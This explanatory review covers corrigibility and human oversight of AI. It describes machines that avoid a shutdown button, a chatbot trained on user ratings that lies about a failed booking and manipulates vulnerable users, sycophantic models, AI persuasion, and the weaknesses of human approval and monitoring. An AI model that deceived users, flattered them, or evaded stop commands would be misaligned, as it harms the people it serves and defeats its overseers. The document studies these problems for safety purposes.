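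The disaster happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, more than the best play in all the other games can add. Adding a shutdown button doesn't change this, because the faulty machine treats the command as evidence about the person's goal, updates its estimate, and still calculates that it should continue.

The outcome improves if engineers program the machine to stop whenever someone tells it to, even if it calculates that it should continue. The game is then worth 0.9 on average, because the person can order the safe action and press the stop button if the machine does something else. But if the machine can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty machine will take it. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut down unnecessarily. Engineers can instead compensate the machine for exactly what it loses by stopping,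 but this fails if avoiding the button brings it any benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that this would require the machine to be uncertain about everything that could matter and to reason without bugs, and that nobody can compute over all possible goals. He would rather rely on one small piece of code that engineers can check. A machine could combine the two ideas, using its uncertainty to decide when to ask in ordinary cases and having a separate stop command for emergencies. But Carey's games show that engineers would have to prevent the machine from getting around that command.

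A machine can also be impossible to correct because it misunderstands why people act. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use a building task that starts with two stacked blocks. The person wants either a two-by-two square or an L, three blocks high with one at the side. The person adds the next block and the robot adds the last.

Suppose the robot starts with a 30 percent probability for the square, and the person wants a square. The person has to put the next block at the side. Someone who wanted an L could put it at the side or on top, so a robot that reads the action literally expects an L-builder to choose the side half of the time. Its probability for the square rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46 percent. The L is still more likely, so the robot adds a block on top and completes an L. The person's only other move, putting the block on top, would have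 ruled out the square. The robot is uncertain about the goal and learns from the person as the theory prescribes, but the person cannot stop it from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants a square. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result, but only for a limited class of games in which one action can make the goal clear. The reasoning also fails if someone who wants an L puts the block at the side without thinking, because that person would get a square.

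### White lies and changeable goals

Even an accurate model of a person can be dangerous, because it can help a machine steer that person, as in Kambhampati's example of white lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, show that a small change to model reconciliation could produce such lies. Suppose a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate with the old map asks why. A true explanation has to mention every blockage, but the false statement that one specific door is blocked would explain the route by itself. If designers drop the rule that every correction must be true, the search for the shortest explanation can produce this lie without any bad motive.

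One study asked 147 people online what they thought of misleading a teammate in an imagined rescue. One group judged misleading a human themselves, a second judged a robot misleading a human, and a third judged misleading a robot themselves. Opinion was split, with few people in the middle, and it made little overall difference whether a person or a robot was misleading the human. People were more willing to mislead a robot, and about 60 percent of the third group approved of telling it a white lie. Nobody in the study was actually deceived, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react on learning that a robot had lied to them.

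Machines can change what people want as well as what they believe. The original assistance game leaves this out because it treats the person's preferences (θ) as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them and would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who would rate each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 for one theory, 0 for two and +100 for three. The highest-scoring policy for any plan longer than two steps is therefore to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Knowing him better would not protect him, because the system chooses this plan by predicting how he will change.

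Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The machine may lock in early views, or pursue a goal the person comes to hate |
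| The person's as it would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help the person improve on that, and may still steer |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's about the next step only | Clickbait can still pay, and the machine can't plan ahead |
| One standard chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the right one |
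| Every version of the person, all of whom must prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

Forbidding all influence would also rule out tutoring programs, which are meant to change people. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### Training on approval

An assistance game rewards the machine for achieving the person's goal, but developers have mostly trained chatbots on how people rate the chatbots' answers, because ratings are easier to collect. People may rate an answer highly because it pleases them, even if it does them no good.

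Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They had a small Meta model that already had safety training talk with simulated users, played by other language models, which rated it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving in harmful ways that it almost never had before.

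Some of this behavior required no knowledge of the individual. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked the trip, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Users couldn't see the error, so the lie worked on anyone. But in conversations modeled on therapy, the chatbot learned to tell users apart. The researchers made some users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the chatbot background information that hinted at this. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked 50 random conversations would see one such user on average, and would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing none.

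Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behavior only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to pick out vulnerable users without anyone intending it. It cannot show how common such users are, because the researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users.

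A milder version of the problem soon reached the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and users found that it praised poor ideas and endorsed risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By its own account, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before the launch. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

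The model flattered people in general, which required little information about any of them. OpenAI said that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The researchers also ran controlled experiments with about 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers higher and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward flattery.

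In 2025 Steve Rathje and colleagues reported similar results for politics, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbot. It influenced their opinions mainly by giving them one-sided facts, but they enjoyed it mainly because it validated them.

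In both studies, a chatbot could have these effects on someone it knew nothing about beforehand. Shomik Jain and colleagues directly tested what the user model contributes. They collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people, then compared models' answers with and without this background. Stored user profiles, like those assistants now keep, produced the largest increases in agreement, 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models echoed a user's political outlook more only when they could infer it from the conversations. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the political result suggests that a better user model can make this type of flattery worse.

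Developers can reduce flattery by targeting it directly. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on prompts designed to elicit flattery, GPT-4o gave flattering answers 14.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 less than 6 percent. The company ran these tests itself, and they covered the obvious kind of flattery that had embarrassed it. They might not detect a model that flattered 2 percent of its users.

### Persuasion

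In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds, and whether it does so better than skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. Most conversations concerned one of ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

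The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

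When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without the limit, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its conversations contained about 37 factual claims without the limit and 12 with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims closely predicted how much opinion moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were very bad at noticing persuaders' false claims.

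AI therefore seems to have won by making many claims rather than through special insight into the individual. It could still respond to what each person wrote, so the experiments don't rule out that a rudimentary user model helped. But an earlier study led by Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalizing the AI's arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. A company or campaign that wanted to sway many people would gain little from profiling them first.

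AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. However, most people who use an assistant talk to it more than once, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

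Limiting length and speed was the only remedy that worked in these experiments, and it still left the AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They note that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that a friend or a doctor might do better against AI.

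The participants in these experiments were not supervising a machine, and an engineer who knows a system well may be harder to persuade than a member of the public. But an off switch is useful only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. In the first off-switch example, waiting was worth 1.2 because the person would refuse the harmful action. If the machine could talk the person into approving everything, waiting would be worth 0, the same as acting without asking.

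## The view that human approval keeps AI safe

Making a machine wait for a person's approval, or giving the person a way to stop it, is a simpler safeguard than an assistance game. It relies on the person rather than on making the machine uncertain about what people want. A supervisor who knows less than the machine, has stopped paying attention, or lacks the time or authority to refuse may approve harmful actions along with good ones.

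### High automation with high control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) proposes rating automation and human control separately, so that designers can aim for a high level of both. A surgical robot has both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Engineers have often assumed that a machine can become more independent only if people give up some control over it. Shneiderman attributes this assumption to the ten-level scale of automation, which runs in a single line from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person.

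Shneiderman doesn't want a person involved in everything. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could respond, so its safety depends on extensive testing and on monitoring many devices in use. He also warns against too much human control, and some machines can block what a person tries to do. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol, and some trains prevent the driver from taking a curve too fast.

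One of Shneiderman's examples of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and the designers were so sure of the software that they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. When the first of two aircraft crashed in 2018, its pilots were in the loop, but Boeing had not told them the software existed. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which is central to Kambhampati's program. But both would have objected to this design, since asking what the pilots believed about the aircraft would have revealed the danger.

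A person can keep high control over a highly automated system by directing each movement, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot. That is harder when the person only approves the result. A programmer who accepts 5,000 lines of code from an AI agent approves thousands of the agent's decisions at once.

### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Under *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

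The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so either a gate or a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, could be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

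These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment still requires organizations that use high-risk systems to make sure their overseers are competent.

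### What the person adds

Approval can improve decisions only if the person has information the machine lacks or notices errors it makes. Researchers test this by having people and AI do the same task alone and together. They call the result augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if the pair does better than either alone.

As in the tutoring studies, researchers report these differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g that includes a small correction for sample size. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. The AI alone scores 70, and people using the AI average 66. Augmentation is (66 − 60) / 10 = 0.6, since the AI improved people's scores, but synergy is (66 − 70) / 10 = −0.4, since they still scored lower than the AI alone.

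Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The average effect size was 0.64 for augmentation, which compares people working with AI to people alone, and −0.23 for synergy, which compares the combination to whichever of the two does better alone. Synergy was 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervisor would.

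One of these studies included two tasks that used the same interface, participants from the same pool, and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, participants apparently couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

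Those experiments mostly used older and simpler AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported on generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, augmentation averaged 0.53, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. Synergy averaged −0.35 across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. This is lower than in 2024, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it isn't clear that the losses have grown.

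The two averages in the update come from mostly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. The test for synergy is also demanding. If a person and an AI are about equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair has to beat that higher score. An organization choosing between them in advance may not know which one is better.

The update is also uncertain because AI agents did nearly all of the work, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They also caution that results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. It is an especially poor guide to whether a supervisor would stop a rare disaster, because the studies measured ordinary speed, accuracy and quality.

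Chess was once a favorite example of synergy between people and computers. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their better method of working with the programs.

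As chess programs improved, the errors that people used to correct largely disappeared, so people had less to add. Programs running alone began to match or beat teams of people and programs. In correspondence chess, where the international federation allows players to consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

A human supervisor has unusually little to add in chess, because the human and the machine can both see the whole board and the goal never changes. In some jobs, people may have something to add even when the machine reasons better. A doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the records, and a manager may know that the company no longer wants what it asked for last week.

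### Attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers consider operators unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also deteriorate when they don't use them, yet someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable systems may require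 the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that skills fade. In one study, hospitals had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Experienced doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the rate. The aviation evidence is better established. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing failures, the skills they would need as supervisors.

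Automation bias can affect people who have every skill they need. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid failed to point out some events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, while students with it responded correctly to only 59 percent, though their gauges showed the same information. When the aid gave wrong instructions, most students followed them.

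Experienced reviewers are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but they still often do. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they thought came from an AI. The most experienced group's accuracy was 82 percent when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

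Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and in one case it requires a second person to check. Skitka and colleagues tested similar remedies in 2000. Training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. However, the crew members worked together, while Article 14 requires two separate checks. Separate checks may catch more errors if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

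In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm and shift the blame for its mistakes to the official who supervises it. A practitioner in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

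Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. Article 14 goes some way towards this by requiring effective oversight. But it doesn't require anyone to test the overseers on cases where the AI is wrong, which would be the most direct evidence that oversight works.

Millions of people now supervise coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer and can ask permission before taking a risky step. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published the month before, reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent.

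A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. Suppose one out of 100 requests is dangerous and six are merely unwanted. An attentive user who refuses those seven approves 93 percent and stops the dangerous one. Someone who refuses seven at random also approves 93 percent, but has only a 7 percent chance of stopping the dangerous one. To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to know which requests deserved a refusal.

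Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to stopping the agent when necessary. This could be an improvement if they watch the work closely instead of clicking through a series of requests. But being able to interrupt the agent doesn't help if it deletes a database while the user is away.

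### Review capacity

Even an attentive supervisor can check only so much in a day. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, batches of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

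The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 percent to 68, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 percent to 21. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84.

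These percentages understate the change because the total tripled. The table converts them into counts per 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the higher percentages applied then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many changes went in without any person reviewing them. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

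Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. The automated reviews may have caught most of the problems, in which case they did more than human approval to keep the code safe.

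The same pressure exists at the companies that build AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line of code. They argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand.

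In some jobs, people have no time to review what a machine does before it takes effect. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilize a market before anyone can react, which makes a trader's authority over them meaningless. Shneiderman notes that crashes caused by such programs have cost billions of dollars in minutes, but market managers can often repair the damage afterwards from records of the trades. After a crash in 2010, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks. These pauses give people time to intervene, although a machine has to trigger them.

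A supervisor with enough time may still lack authority in practice. A reviewer at a company that counts merged pull requests has a reason not to hold up a colleague's work. If refusals bring complaints and approvals don't, people will learn to approve, even if their job description gives them full power to refuse.

### Competition

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that human approval is unlikely to survive competition. Some people had proposed building only "tool" AIs, which give advice and leave the action to people. Gwern replies that an AI acting on its own will be more useful, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. It will also become more intelligent, because it can choose what to examine, which experiments to run and where to use its computing power. Gwern therefore expects companies, investors and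 armies that keep people in the loop to lose to those that don't.

Suppose an agent does a job in 60 steps of 10 seconds each. Without approval, it finishes in 10 minutes. If it has to wait a minute for a person to approve each step, it takes 70 minutes, and a competitor's agent that works without approval can do seven jobs in that time. Approving the steps in groups of ten would cut the time to 16 minutes, but each approval would then cover ten steps instead of one.

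The past decade supports much of this argument. Programmers let agents run unasked, and the company that He and colleagues studied shifted much of its review to software without anyone ordering it to reduce human checks. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. A company that sees human review as a bottleneck has a strong reason to do less of it.

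But competition doesn't always favor the fastest machine. If skipping the checks causes mistakes that cost more than the time saved, the careful company should do better, provided that companies pay for their own mistakes. A bank that loses its own money has a reason to check its trading programs. The argument is strongest when the harm falls on other people or comes too rarely to affect a company's accounts, as is true of many of the dangers human approval is supposed to prevent.

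Rules that bind every competitor can reduce the pressure. Airlines don't compete by removing the second pilot, because regulators won't allow it. Article 14 could have the same effect on high-risk AI in Europe once it applies. But it wouldn't bind a company that sells only in other markets, and it covers particular uses rather than every powerful system.

### How people and machines correct each other

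In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) conclude mathematically that whether synergy is possible depends less on how accurate the human and the machine each are overall than on whether each can correct the other's errors.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a person in 800, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the person in 80, and neither in 20. If they keep any answer they agree on and the person settles disagreements, the pair beats the AI only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they overrule its right answers. Someone who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would, on average, correct 40 errors and overrule 90 right answers. The pair would then be right in 850 cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI, as in the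 experiments.

If the AI improves until it is right in 980 cases, the person alone is right in just 16 cases and the AI alone in 196. The person then improves the results only by overruling the AI rarely and with great precision. Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap" in clinical studies, in which doctors working with a much stronger AI corrected it less. They also found that synergy is still possible despite some automation bias if doctors and AI tend to make different mistakes.

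People are most likely to make different mistakes from an AI when they have different information. Psychologists use the term "broken leg" cases for those where a person has relevant information that a formula lacks. In the original example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. He was right, but one success doesn't show how often people in his position would be right.

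Dividing the work between a person and an AI may give better results than having the person review all of it. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work also means that a person no longer approves everything. If an AI sorts out the clear X-rays and a radiologist reads only the doubtful ones, the pair may make fewer mistakes overall, but nobody will catch an error among the X-rays the AI called clear.

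People could also learn when to trust the AI if they found out whether they or the AI had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and didn't tell them the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on the outcome.

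Synergy was −0.31 when people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, and 0.30 when they had both. The second figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, explanations could plausibly mislead people until they have seen some convincing ones turn out to be wrong.

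Supervisors of dangerous machines may seldom get such feedback. They may never learn whether an action they refused would have done harm. If they approve a bad action, the consequences may appear months later or be too serious for them to learn by trial and error.

Another way to improve attention is to make people answer for their approvals. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until they could. The auditors would not penalize anyone for doing poorly, since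 the aim is to find gaps in understanding.

A company wouldn't have to audit every project. If its staff failed to understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such failure. If they failed to understand one in 20, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has yet published results from such audits, and they would take researchers' time. But they would test whether the person who approved a project understood it, which approval rates and job titles can't show.

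### A veto that lowers average performance

A safety check may be worth having even if it makes the machine's results worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 review that augmentation can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A stronger reason is that some mistakes matter far more than others.

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, of which 999 are worth 1 each and one is a disaster worth −500. Without supervision, the total is 999 − 500 = 499. With a supervisor who wrongly blocks 5 percent of the good actions and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the disaster, the average total is 949 − 250 = 699. But the share of correct decisions falls from 99.9 percent to about 95 percent, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the supervisor had made things worse.

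Most such studies would not include the disaster. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing it, a participant who judges 30 cases has about a 3 percent chance of seeing one. The negative results on synergy are therefore good evidence against adding a person to routine decisions where the AI is more accurate, but weak evidence against a human veto on rare and very harmful actions.

The veto still has to work some of the time. In this example, a supervisor who caught one disaster in ten would only break even, before counting wages. People find it harder to detect things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a particular object missed it 7 percent of the time when it was in half the images, and 30 percent of the time when it was in one in 100.

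A 30 percent miss rate would be good enough here, but those volunteers knew what they were looking for and had little else to do. Airports partly address a similar problem by having X-ray machines occasionally insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. This helps keep screeners alert and records how many of the fakes they miss. An employer could similarly mix in a few harmless fake requests that a careful supervisor should refuse among an agent's real requests for permission.
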